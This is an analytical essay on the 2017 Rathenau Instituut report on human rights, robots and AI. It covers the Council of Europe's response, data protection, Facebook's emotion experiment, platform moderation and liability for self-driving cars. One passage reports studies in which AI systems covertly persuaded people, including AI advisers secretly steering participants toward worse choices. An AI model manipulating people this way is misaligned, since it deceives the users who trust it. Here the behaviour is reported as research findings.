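# How Gerritsen and van Est judged existing human rights under strain from AI and robotics

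## The report, its authors and the rights it tested

*Human rights in the robot age* (2017) is an expert report on how robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and virtual reality affect human rights in Europe. Rinie van Est and Joost Gerritsen wrote it, with help from Linda Kool, for the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the social effects of new technology. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) commissioned and funded the report. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union, with 46 member states today. PACE consists of members of those states' national parliaments and can recommend action to governments but cannot legislate.

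Most of the report concerns rights that Europeans already had in 2017, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and a fair trial. Van Est and Gerritsen asked whether each right still protected people when machines collect data about them, sort them and make some of the decisions. Their answers vary a good deal from right to right, which is easy to miss because the report ends with a single warning about all the rights.

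### Why PACE asked

The Council of Europe had faced a similar problem with genetics. In 1991 PACE advised it to prepare a convention on bioethics, which led to the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty on biology and medicine. Its second article ranks the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. By 2015 people inside the organisation suspected that digital technology needed a similar response. Its bioethics committee held a conference on emerging technologies that May and saw "a clear need" to look into them. A motion in PACE followed in June, and in September Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French Socialist, became rapporteur, the member who drafts a report for the Assembly to vote on. He was given the job because some of Oviedo's principles, such as respect for autonomy and informed consent, were thought to be possibly worth applying outside medicine.

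PACE asked the Rathenau Instituut for a background study. Van Est, a research coordinator there with a background in applied physics and political science, had written for years about technology that comes close to the body and private life. Gerritsen is a privacy and data lawyer. He has practised since 2010 and co-founded a Dutch association of AI lawyers in 2022, according to Utrecht University's *Mr. J.B.A. (Joost) Gerritsen*. The two do not say who wrote which part, so every judgement in the text has to be attributed to both.

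Van Est presented the study to Le Déaut's committee in December 2016, some months before the research ended. Le Déaut (2017), in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, thanks both men and bases his main chapters on discussions with the institute and other experts. Whole passages of the two texts are almost identical. Where PACE agrees with van Est and Gerritsen, it is mostly repeating its own adviser, so the agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

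### Six technologies, seven rights

The desk research ran from July 2016 to April 2017 and drew chiefly on documents from international organisations such as the Council of Europe and the European Commission. Van Est and Gerritsen start from two trends in engineering. In the first, biology becomes technology, as people engineer genes, cells and organs much as they engineer bridges. In the second, technology becomes biology, as machines take on properties of living things such as autonomy and intelligent behaviour. The Oviedo Convention had dealt with the first trend. Van Est and Gerritsen thought human rights lawyers had paid little attention to the second, and they confined themselves to it.

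Gerritsen and van Est picked six technologies: self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches (apps and devices that monitor people and nudge their habits), AI for sorting people into social categories, AI in the courts, and virtual and augmented reality. They based the choice on four characteristics: whether a technology has a physical body, whether it acts without human control, whether it looks like a machine or a person, and whether it alters how the user perceives the world. The selection is sensible, though six cases cannot represent the whole field, as they acknowledge. They also left out predictive policing, explaining that the Council of Europe had already covered it.

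The main chapter is organized by right rather than by technology, so self-driving cars appear under both data protection and liability. It has seven headings: private and family life, human dignity, possessions, safety and liability, freedom of expression, discrimination, and fair trial. Safety and liability differs from the others because "tort rights", meaning claims to compensation for damage, come mainly from national civil law and EU product rules, and the test for them is different from the test for rights that a human rights court enforces.

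### The law they tested, and whom it binds

Gerritsen and van Est's main standard was the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which every Council of Europe member has ratified. It guarantees, among other things, a fair trial (Article 6), respect for private and family life (Article 8), freedom of expression (Article 10) and the enjoyment of the other rights without discrimination (Article 14). A person who has exhausted the national courts can take a complaint against a state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

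For personal data, van Est and Gerritsen added Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. States that join it must apply principles of fair and lawful processing in their own law, and must let people find out whether someone holds data about them and have errors corrected. The Council of Europe was modernising the treaty while they wrote.

Gerritsen and van Est also considered EU law where it was relevant, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Unlike the two treaties, the GDPR puts duties directly on the companies and public bodies that process data. The EU adopted it in 2016, but it did not apply until 25 May 2018, a year after the report appeared. On data protection, they were therefore judging a directive that was about to be replaced and a regulation that nobody had yet enforced.

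The ECHR binds states, but most of the actors in the report are companies. Someone whom Facebook has profiled cannot take Facebook to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Convention covers companies' conduct only indirectly, through the doctrine of positive obligations. Under this doctrine, a state must refrain from violating a right and must also take reasonable steps to protect people from violations by private parties. The Court applied it to private life in *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985). A sixteen-year-old with a mental disability had been unable to have the man who abused her prosecuted because of a gap in Dutch criminal law. The Court held the Netherlands responsible for the gap, although no official had harmed her.

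Van Est and Gerritsen sometimes write as though a company could itself interfere with Article 8. Strictly, the complaint has to be made against the state, and the question is whether the government has done enough to control the company's conduct. Such a case is harder to win because the Court leaves governments considerable room to choose how they meet a positive obligation. The obligation therefore seldom requires one particular rule about profiling or robots.

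### How to read the findings

Readers have to infer from the discussion how each right fared, because Gerritsen and van Est give no scores. Their findings fall into roughly three kinds.

- The law covers the case. Data protection rules, for instance, can reach something as slight as the IP address that identifies a device on the internet.
- The law covers the case but people cannot use it in practice. A right to contest an automated decision is of little help to a shopper who never learns that software has raised the price.
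- The meaning of the law is unclear. Nobody had settled whether Facebook owes the public the duties of a news editor.

This sorting is an aid to reading and is not van Est and Gerritsen's own, but it fits how they phrase their advice. Their closing list has eleven headings, and under ten of them they say only that the Council of Europe "could" do something, such as form an opinion, offer guidelines or clarify how far a right extends. Much of what they found missing was an authoritative answer about what existing rights mean.

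### The case for a new convention

Melanie Peters, then the institute's director, wrote in the preface that the human rights framework is "a practical starting point" for policy makers, and that certain rights need clarification. Van Est and Gerritsen were much more pessimistic in the final chapter, where they wrote that "a serious erosion of human rights is taking place" because hardly anyone has debated the matter.

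Gerritsen and van Est argue that privacy and anonymity are being lost through many small decisions. Each new application sets off its own debate in which privacy is weighed against security or economic interests, and privacy usually gives way. When Dutch consumers worried about shops that tracked their phones over Wi-Fi, two members of the government told them to switch their phones off. No single outcome abolishes privacy or anonymity, but together they steadily reduce both, without any parliament having voted for this. Gerritsen and van Est argue that the Oviedo Convention shows lawmakers can instead let the individual's interest prevail unless strict conditions are met. Their main recommendation was therefore that PACE call for a convention on human rights in the robot age, covering the internet, connected devices, robotics, AI and virtual reality. They also proposed a right not to be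 measured, analysed or coached and a right to meaningful human contact, but left open whether these were new rights or clarifications of existing ones.

The point about accumulation is good and does not depend on any particular gadget. The claim that rights are eroding across the board is weaker, because it rests on examples that mostly concern privacy, with no measure of how well people could exercise their rights before. The main example of harm to the right to a fair trial is American. The claim that there was "scarcely any" debate is hard to reconcile with the authors' own evidence, which includes the GDPR, years of Council of Europe work on big data, and the 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive on storing telecommunications data.

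If the main problem is that nobody has said what the rights mean, court rulings and guidelines could settle that without a convention. A treaty is the better remedy only if the balance itself is wrong and governments are willing to bind themselves to a different one. The Oviedo Convention is a mixed precedent, since Germany and the United Kingdom had still not signed it after twenty years.

### What PACE took up

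The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) unanimously adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, on 28 April 2017. Its members followed much of the expert advice. They asked for guidelines on transparency in profiling, on persuasive software that respects users' dignity, and on common standards for courts that use AI. They also wanted recognition of "new rights in terms of respect for private and family life". These were the ability to refuse profiling, location tracking and the influence of a "coach", and, for elderly and disabled people in care, the choice of a human being over a robot. The second right is narrower than the one van Est and Gerritsen had in mind, because they thought a loss of human contact could also do harm outside care.

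PACE's final text omits the call for a convention. It asks the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, to finish modernising Convention 108 and to have its expert bodies study the rest. The established rights to freedom of expression and non-discrimination appear only in a paragraph mainly about armed drones and targeted killing, and the text doesn't mention the duties of Google or Facebook as gatekeepers of information. Between the Le Déaut committee's approval of the draft in March and the final vote, the Assembly added the paragraph on drones, a reminder of Article 2 of the Oviedo Convention and a clause on human responsibility for what AI systems do.

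### The Framework Convention on AI

A convention did follow seven years later, though it did not come directly from van Est and Gerritsen's work. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the consultations, traces the history in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe set up an expert committee in 2019 to study whether a legal framework was feasible. In 2020 PACE called for "strong and swift action", arguing that soft law and self-regulation had not been enough. A second committee then drafted the treaty with the 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

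The Council of Europe's AI convention applies existing rights and creates neither of the two new rights that van Est and Gerritsen proposed. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes its purpose as a common baseline that keeps activities across the life cycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does create new duties for states. They must have the risks of AI systems assessed and reduced, consider bans or moratoria where a use may be incompatible with human rights, secure remedies for victims, set up independent oversight and ensure that people learn when they are dealing with an AI system. The last duty comes closest to a right to human contact, but under it a patient would only be told that the carer is a machine. The treaty is also narrower than the one van Est and Gerritsen asked for, since it deals with AI and not with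 connected devices or virtual reality as such.

The treaty is weaker still on companies. A state may apply the treaty's obligations to private actors directly, or it may take "other measures" to the same end. Norway chose the first course and Ukraine the second, according to their declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence at all. CAIDP reports that civil society groups warned during the drafting that a security exemption could help authoritarian governments. Van Est and Gerritsen feared surveillance by both companies and states, so for them a treaty would have mattered most in these two areas.

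The treaty also does not seem to be in force yet. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, by the Council of Europe's count (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The same monthly lists for September and November record no other step on this treaty. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. With two known ratifications, it needs three more, at least two of them from member states. A new steering committee has been responsible for encouraging ratifications since January 2026, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*. LexBlog explains that the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the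 fifth ratification. Even a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring it into force only on 1 April 2027.

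## Online platforms and connected devices: data protection, private life and free expression

European data protection law already had a wide reach in 2017, and van Est and Gerritsen found little wrong with its scope. Convention 108 defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website visitor's changing IP address counts as personal data if the site's operator has legal means of finding out who the visitor is. The rules apply to any type of machine, so they cover a car that logs its route and a care robot that reads an old person's face as well as a website. Regulators had begun to enforce these rules, and the Dutch data protection authority had imposed penalty payments on a company that tracked passers-by through their phones' Wi-Fi signals.

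### Consent and connected devices

Informed consent, one of the main legal grounds for processing data, was the weak point in data protection. Websites at least asked for it, though some used "cookie walls" that shut out anyone who refused tracking. Connected devices make refusal harder. Van Est and Gerritsen argued that the more smart meters, televisions, cars and wristbands surround people, the less they can control what each device collects. In 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained that the fitness app Runkeeper tracked its users and passed on their data even when they were not using it.

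Van Est and Gerritsen were right about consent, but it is only one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. A company can also rely on a contract, a legal duty or its own "legitimate interests", and some smart meters are in homes because legislation requires them. Whatever the ground, the company must collect no more data than it needs, keep the data secure and use it for a stated purpose. If people cannot realistically refuse a hundred devices, stricter limits on collection would probably help them more than better consent forms. Van Est and Gerritsen recommended only that the Council of Europe "takes a stance" on mass data processing.

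### Can lawful processing violate private life?

Van Est and Gerritsen's most important legal claim is that a company or state can obey every data protection rule and still interfere with private life under Article 8 of the ECHR. Data protection law governs how others handle information about a person, while Article 8 also protects autonomy, self-determination and personal development. Someone could therefore collect data lawfully and then use it to steer a person in ways Article 8 is meant to prevent. They cited no judgment that applied this reasoning.

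The claim is true as worded but weak, because an interference is not necessarily a violation. The European Court of Human Rights treats a state's mere storage of information about someone's private life as an interference, but the state can justify it by showing that the storage had a legal basis and a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. The practical question is whether lawful processing can fail that test.

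In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of two people who had not been convicted, as British statute allowed. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because keeping such records indefinitely, whatever the suspected offence, was disproportionate. It drew partly on Convention 108, so the case shows that national law can fall short of data protection principles as well as Article 8, but not that the principles themselves were too weak.

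An employer can also breach data protection law without the Court finding a violation of Article 8. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager who suspected theft installed hidden cameras above the tills without giving staff the notice that Spanish data protection law required. The Court found no violation because the filming was brief and the Spanish courts had weighed the interests properly. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), where an employer had read a worker's messages, the Court did find a violation because the Romanian courts had not checked, among other things, whether the worker had received proper warning. Both cases concerned the state's positive obligations and depended on how well national courts had supervised a private employer.

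Another objection to the claim is that data protection law itself requires fairness and proportionality, so processing that violates Article 8 will often break the GDPR too. The claim matters most where nobody processes personal data, for instance when a website tests persuasive designs on visitors it cannot identify. Van Est and Gerritsen mentioned this situation only in passing, though it is the best argument for going beyond data protection.

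### Facebook's emotion experiment

Websites and apps constantly run A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen groups and keeps the version that produces more clicks, purchases or time spent. Van Est and Gerritsen compared the resulting designs with slot machines, whose designers try to draw gamblers into a trance in which they play only to keep playing. Their main example of an experiment on unwitting people was one Facebook ran in January 2012.

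Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, ranked by an algorithm. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered that selection for one week for 689,003 people who used the site in English (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). One group saw fewer positive posts from friends and another saw fewer negative ones. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, but users could still find it on the friend's page. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

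The researchers then counted the emotional words among the roughly 122 million words that the users themselves wrote. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that they still mattered, because at Facebook's scale even the smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

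According to van Est and Gerritsen, Facebook tried to influence the emotions of almost 700,000 people by showing them mostly positive or negative feeds, and "evidently" interfered with their autonomy and freedom of thought. This overstates what happened. Roughly half of the participants were controls, in two of four groups that each had about 155,000 people who posted during the week. It is also unclear whether anyone's mood changed, because people may simply have matched the tone of their friends' posts, as the legal scholar Michelle Meyer pointed out in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*.

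The complaint about consent holds however small the effect was. The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent, but Facebook did not add the word "research" to its user agreement until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, later expressed concern that the data collection may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting participants opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US rules on human research.

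### Whether psychologists' ethics codes should apply

Van Est and Gerritsen argued that people should not have less protection just because the experimenter is a company and not a psychologist. The Dutch psychologists' code requires respect for privacy and fundamental rights, treats informed consent as important and lets clients complain. The moral argument is convincing, since the risk to the person is the same whoever runs the experiment, but such codes are a weak legal remedy. They bind only members of the profession, and the heaviest penalty van Est and Gerritsen mentioned is loss of membership, which can't affect an engineer who never joined. People also can't complain about an experiment they don't know about. Van Est and Gerritsen therefore asked the Council of Europe to clarify whether companies should follow the same codes, and suggested principles of fair persuasion, including openness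 about the methods used.

Applying the codes would not necessarily have stopped Facebook's experiment. US research rules let an ethics board relax the consent requirements if four conditions are met: the risk is minimal, the change does not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the change, and participants get information afterwards where appropriate. Meyer argued that a board could have approved the experiment on these terms, because Facebook alters its feed constantly and the study was probably no riskier than ordinary use. She did not think a board could have waived consent altogether. In her view, Facebook should have given users some information about the study and a chance to decline, and told them about it afterwards.

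Meyer admitted that this is somewhat circular, because the more companies manipulate people in daily life, the easier it becomes to call another manipulation a minimal risk. But she warned that if only academics face strict rules, companies will run the same experiments alone and publish nothing. Van Est and Gerritsen could answer that their proposal covers companies too. They would then need a threshold for requiring consent, since few people would want a consent form before a shop tests the colour of a button, but they did not suggest one. Facebook announced changes to its research practices in October 2014 after the public outcry, which at least suggests that publication can put pressure on companies.

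Even university ethics review gives limited protection. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines a study in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum between late 2024 and early 2025 to see whether they could change people's minds. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

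The best evidence on covert political influence is fairly reassuring. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a trial with 3,160 people in which eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, against 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Covert influence may be more effective in personal advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which AI advisers secretly promoted the worse option to people choosing, say, a fitness tracker or a response to criticism at work. Preferences for inferior options rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, and most participants still called the advisers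 helpful, though the experiment had only 233 participants. Van Est and Gerritsen thought that people who are unaware of being influenced are "practically defenceless". That seems too general, but it may well be right when people have asked for advice and trust the adviser.

### News feeds and free expression

Article 10 of the ECHR protects the freedom to receive and impart information "without interference by public authority". Here too, a complaint about Facebook has to be made against the state, and the Court has made such complaints hard to win. In *Appleby v. the United Kingdom* (2003), campaigners could not compel the private owner of a shopping centre to let them collect signatures there, because they had other ways to reach the public. A user banned by Facebook would get the same answer unless the platform had become practically indispensable.

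Van Est and Gerritsen were concerned with gatekeepers, platforms that largely determine what information people see. They discussed the familiar worry about "filter bubbles", in which personalised feeds and search results hide opposing views, but cited a 2016 review by Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues that found no empirical reason for strong concern. The review did not rule out problems if personalisation improved and became people's main source of news. At the time, about 12% of internet users relied mainly on social media for news.

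Later experiments have mostly supported their caution about bubbles, but not about ranking in general. During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports no measurable change in polarization, extremity or belief in false claims. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked feeds on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 campaign, without the company's cooperation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports that seeing fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Ranking can therefore affect users' attitudes even if they are not in a bubble.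 Both studies were American and covered a few months at most, so they cannot rule out slower effects.

Removing posts raises a more direct problem for free expression than ranking them. In September 2016 Facebook took down a post with the famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, because it broke the site's rule on nudity. Facebook restored the picture after protests. An algorithm had probably flagged the post and a human moderator had then confirmed the decision, so van Est and Gerritsen concluded that automation does not remove human bias.

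They also expected legal pressure to cause more such mistakes. Germany was then drafting a law with fines of up to €50 million for social networks that failed to remove unlawful posts quickly. Because hate speech had no authoritative definition, cautious companies would delete too much. The German parliament passed the law in June 2017, with a deadline of 24 hours for manifestly unlawful posts and normally seven days for other unlawful ones. The reasoning about incentives is good, since the law punished failure to delete and set no comparable fine for deleting lawful speech. It is hard to establish from outside the companies how much lawful speech was removed as a result.

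### Were Google and Facebook editors?

Van Est and Gerritsen wanted the Council of Europe to decide whether Google and Facebook were news editors, with the "public watchdog" duties the Court expects of the press. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said Facebook was neither a traditional media company nor a traditional technology company.

The question was less open than Gerritsen and van Est suggested. In 2011 the Committee of Ministers had recommended a broader notion of media, with criteria such as editorial control, and graduated duties for services that met only some of the criteria. The Court had also begun to decide when websites are liable for users' comments. In *Delfi* (2015) it accepted Estonia's decision to hold a news portal liable for readers' hateful comments, and in *MTE and Index.hu* (2016) it rejected Hungary's decision to impose liability for comments that were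 merely offensive. Neither case involved a platform that ranks the news.

The term "editor" also combines liability for what is published with the freedom to leave things out, which lawmakers may want to keep apart. An editor's liability would have given Facebook even more reason to delete doubtful posts, and an editor's freedom would have let it defend removing the napalm photograph as an editorial choice. Users needed platforms to have duties about how they rank and remove other people's speech, which is a different job from editing a newspaper.

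### The ministers' reply

On 17 October 2017, the Committee of Ministers adopted its reply to the recommendation from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which published the reply two days later. The Committee agreed with the recommendation's "general thrust" and pointed mainly to work already done or under way. On transparency, it cited the modernisation of Convention 108 and recommendations on profiling (2010) and on business and human rights (2016). On social consequences, it cited its big data guidelines of January 2017. On the proposed new guidelines, it said existing activities would address "some of these".

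The reply mentioned neither persuasion software, on which PACE had asked for guidelines, nor the role of gatekeepers. It also understated the work under way. The Council of Europe's media committee was already drafting a recommendation on internet intermediaries and a study of algorithms, according to its *CDMSI comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102 (2017)* (2017).

### Data protection since 2017

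The modernised treaty, Convention 108+, opened for signature in October 2018 but still lacks the 38 ratifications it needs. Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The treaty's new provisions include duties to protect data by design and prove compliance, and rights concerning automated decisions. Most EU residents have had similar protection under the GDPR since 2018, so the delay matters more to people outside the EU.

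The GDPR strengthened consent on the web. In *Planet49* (2019) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box is not consent, and in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) it held that Facebook's commercial interest in personalised advertising could not replace consent. Neither ruling makes it easier for people to refuse data collection by sensors in public places, such as those on lamp posts.

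The e-Privacy Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in January 2017, would have helped there. The draft covered communication between machines and the tracking of phones through the signals they emit. Van Est and Gerritsen wrote that it "will replace" the older e-Privacy Directive, but member states and the European Parliament never agreed on a text, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The 2002 directive therefore remains the basis of Europe's cookie rules. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives owners of connected devices access to the data those devices generate but does not stop the collection.

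In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR. The original text would have treated information as personal data only for organisations that could realistically identify the person, and would have made it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. It also included browser settings that automatically tell websites whether a user accepts tracking. These settings would reduce the burden of constant consent requests, but the narrower definition of personal data would remove some of the broad coverage that van Est and Gerritsen had relied on.

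### Rules on persuasion

The Council of Europe later addressed experiments and persuasion in non-binding texts. In 2019 the Committee of Ministers warned that personalised algorithmic persuasion could affect people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently. It encouraged states to consider protection beyond data protection law, which is close to what van Est and Gerritsen had argued about Article 8. An April 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems called for prior, informed consent to computational experiments likely to have significant effects on human rights, and for a ban on those designed to deceive or exploit. Requiring consent only where significant effects are likely adds a threshold that the 2017 proposal lacked, but it might also have exempted Facebook's experiment.

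EU law on manipulation is binding but narrow. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The ban applies only if the technique causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A change of one word in a thousand would hardly qualify, nor would most of the persuasion that worried van Est and Gerritsen, such as an app that keeps someone scrolling for an extra half hour. They objected to the loss of autonomy itself, whether or not it led to other harm.

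### Gatekeepers under the Digital Services Act

In March 2018 the Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation on internet intermediaries that its media committee had been drafting. It recommends that states adjust the duties of platforms that curate or edit content, including by algorithm, to the role each one plays, and that platforms respect human rights, explain their decisions and offer users a remedy. This answers the question about editors in principle, but it is advice to governments and leaves the details to them.

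The EU turned much the same approach into law with the Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. Platforms keep their exemption from liability for users' unlawful posts as long as they do not know about them, or act promptly once they do. In return they owe duties that a newspaper editor does not:

- They must give reasons for removing a post, and may not leave complaints about removals to software alone.
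- They must disclose the main criteria by which they rank content.
- Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including free expression and media pluralism.

Under these rules, Facebook would have had to explain its decision to the person who posted the napalm photograph. That person could also have taken the dispute to an independent body, although that body could not have forced Facebook to restore the picture. The Act has also replaced most of the German law on removals. Since August 2025, a separate regulation, the European Media Freedom Act, has required the largest platforms to give recognised news outlets reasons and normally 24 hours to respond before restricting their content for breaking the platform's rules.

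Enforcement has been slow. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading account badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned the ranking or removal of news. The risk assessments, which matter most for feeds, depend heavily on what the companies report about themselves, so researchers' access to platform data may be as important for free expression as any duty on removal.

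## Self-driving cars: safety and liability

A self-driving car raises the same data protection questions as other connected devices, but it can also injure people. Whether they get compensation depends on tort law. Van Est and Gerritsen followed the legal scholar Cees van Dam in arguing that tort rights are human rights, because the ECHR obliges states to provide an effective remedy and national tort law often supplies it.

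### How far liability is a human rights matter

Liability for a car crash becomes a human rights issue when someone dies or is badly hurt. The European Court of Human Rights expects states to take measures to reduce road accidents and to have courts that can establish who was responsible. In *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), which concerned a man seriously injured in a car crash, the Court held that a civil claim can be a sufficient remedy where nobody caused the harm on purpose. The Court can also object to a particular tort rule, as it did in *Howald Moor v. Switzerland* (2014), where it found a violation because a ten-year time limit had run out before asbestos victims could know they were ill.

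Human rights law gives much less guidance on how to divide liability, which was van Est and Gerritsen's main concern. A state may make the driver, the manufacturer or an insurer pay, as long as the victim can realistically claim compensation. That is impossible if the victim can never prove anything against anyone, so for human rights the difficulty of proof matters more than exactly how liability is divided.

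### One crash at different levels of automation

Van Est and Gerritsen based their analysis on the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering association.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or intervenes briefly | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver |
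| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over on request | Car |
| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions and copes if nobody takes over | Car |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Car |

Van Est and Gerritsen found the liability rules fairly clear when a car at automation levels 0 to 2 hits a pedestrian. The driver may have to pay damages unless the cause was force majeure, an event beyond anyone's control. A sudden fault in the car does not usually count as force majeure. The manufacturer is liable if the car was defective, whether in its brakes or its software, and the road authority may be liable if the road was unsafe. The British government concluded in July 2016 that existing driver assistance needed no new legislation.

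When a car at level 3 or 4 crashes, the driver may have been entitled to let it drive. The software may have failed to recognise a pedestrian, or a roadside transmitter may have failed to send a warning. It was unclear whether such a transmitter counted as road equipment, for which the road authority is responsible. Assistance systems also change what people can expect of a driver. Someone whose car warned of a slippery road can hardly claim that a skid was unforeseeable, and a driver may be at fault for never switching on collision avoidance. The injured person generally has to prove the defect, which is difficult when several connected systems could have caused the crash.

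This difficulty was probably smaller for a pedestrian than for another motorist. Van Est and Gerritsen wrote that a driver's liability to other motorised road users generally depends on fault, but several countries give pedestrians stronger protection. In the Netherlands the car's owner must compensate them except in force majeure, and in Germany the car's registered keeper is liable regardless of fault. EU law also requires motor insurance and lets victims claim directly from the insurer. In those countries, the hard question is mostly how the insurer and the manufacturer share the cost afterwards. The difficulty was more serious for pedestrians in Britain, who had to prove negligence.

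Van Est and Gerritsen thought responsibility would move to the manufacturer at level 5. They compared the occupant to a bus passenger, who has no control over the vehicle and to whom the bus company owes the highest standard of care. The comparison doesn't quite fit because it concerns the company's duty to passengers, not pedestrians, and bus companies usually run buses rather than build them. It supports holding the operator of a driverless taxi service liable at least as much as it supports holding the manufacturer liable.

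### "Hands off" and "eyes off"

Van Est and Gerritsen wrote that drivers can temporarily take their hands off the wheel at level 3 and their eyes off the road at level 4. These labels don't match the SAE definitions they quoted beside them. At level 3, the car performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, and the person only has to respond when it requests help. "Eyes off" therefore begins at level 3, while some level 2 systems allow "hands off" as long as the driver keeps watching. At level 4, the car can also bring itself to safety if nobody responds.

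The error could change who is to blame. If a level 3 driver was reading when the pedestrian stepped out, the "hands off" label suggests that the driver should have been watching the road. Under SAE's definition, the driver did nothing wrong unless the car had asked for help or obviously failed. Courts need not follow SAE's scale, though, because it describes engineering, not liability. The US Department of Transportation likewise noted that deciding who counts as the "driver" does not necessarily decide who pays.

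### Tesla and Volvo

Tesla said that drivers had to make sure Autopilot was doing the right thing, and that they had accepted in its terms and conditions that the system was still in a "beta" or test phase. Van Est and Gerritsen objected that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a pedestrian could be an unwilling participant in Tesla's experiment. Volvo had promised in October 2015 to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. In Volvo's own survey, 79% of respondents expected manufacturers to do so.

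Tesla's Autopilot was a level 2 system that the driver had to supervise, although Van Est and Gerritsen discussed it under levels 3 and 4. Volvo's promise, by contrast, concerned cars that would drive without supervision. A promise in a press release would also give a pedestrian only a weak basis for suing.

The objection to Tesla's terms is sound, but EU law had already largely dealt with the problem. The 1985 directive on defective products prevented manufacturers from excluding liability to an injured person by contract, so the terms could not have blocked even the owner's claim. The terms could still have affected whether the car counted as defective, since a clear warning to keep watching lowers the level of safety people are entitled to expect. The name "Autopilot" has the opposite effect, and Germany asked Tesla in October 2016 to stop using it in advertising.

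### Black boxes

A black box records what a car did before a crash, which can help show whether a person or the software was in control. The German government had already adopted a draft law requiring one in semi-autonomous cars. Van Est and Gerritsen accepted the benefit but warned that tracking and recording also intrude on privacy. They also saw a problem with access to the data, citing an April 2017 *Guardian* article that found Tesla released its cars' data when it suited the company.

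The eventual German law reduces the conflict by limiting what the car stores. The car records the time and its position when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when the system develops a fault. The keeper must hand over these data if someone needs them for a claim after a crash, and the data must normally be deleted after six months. This is a good compromise for showing who was in control, but the data can't show why the software missed a pedestrian. For that, a court may need sensor recordings and technical documents from the manufacturer.

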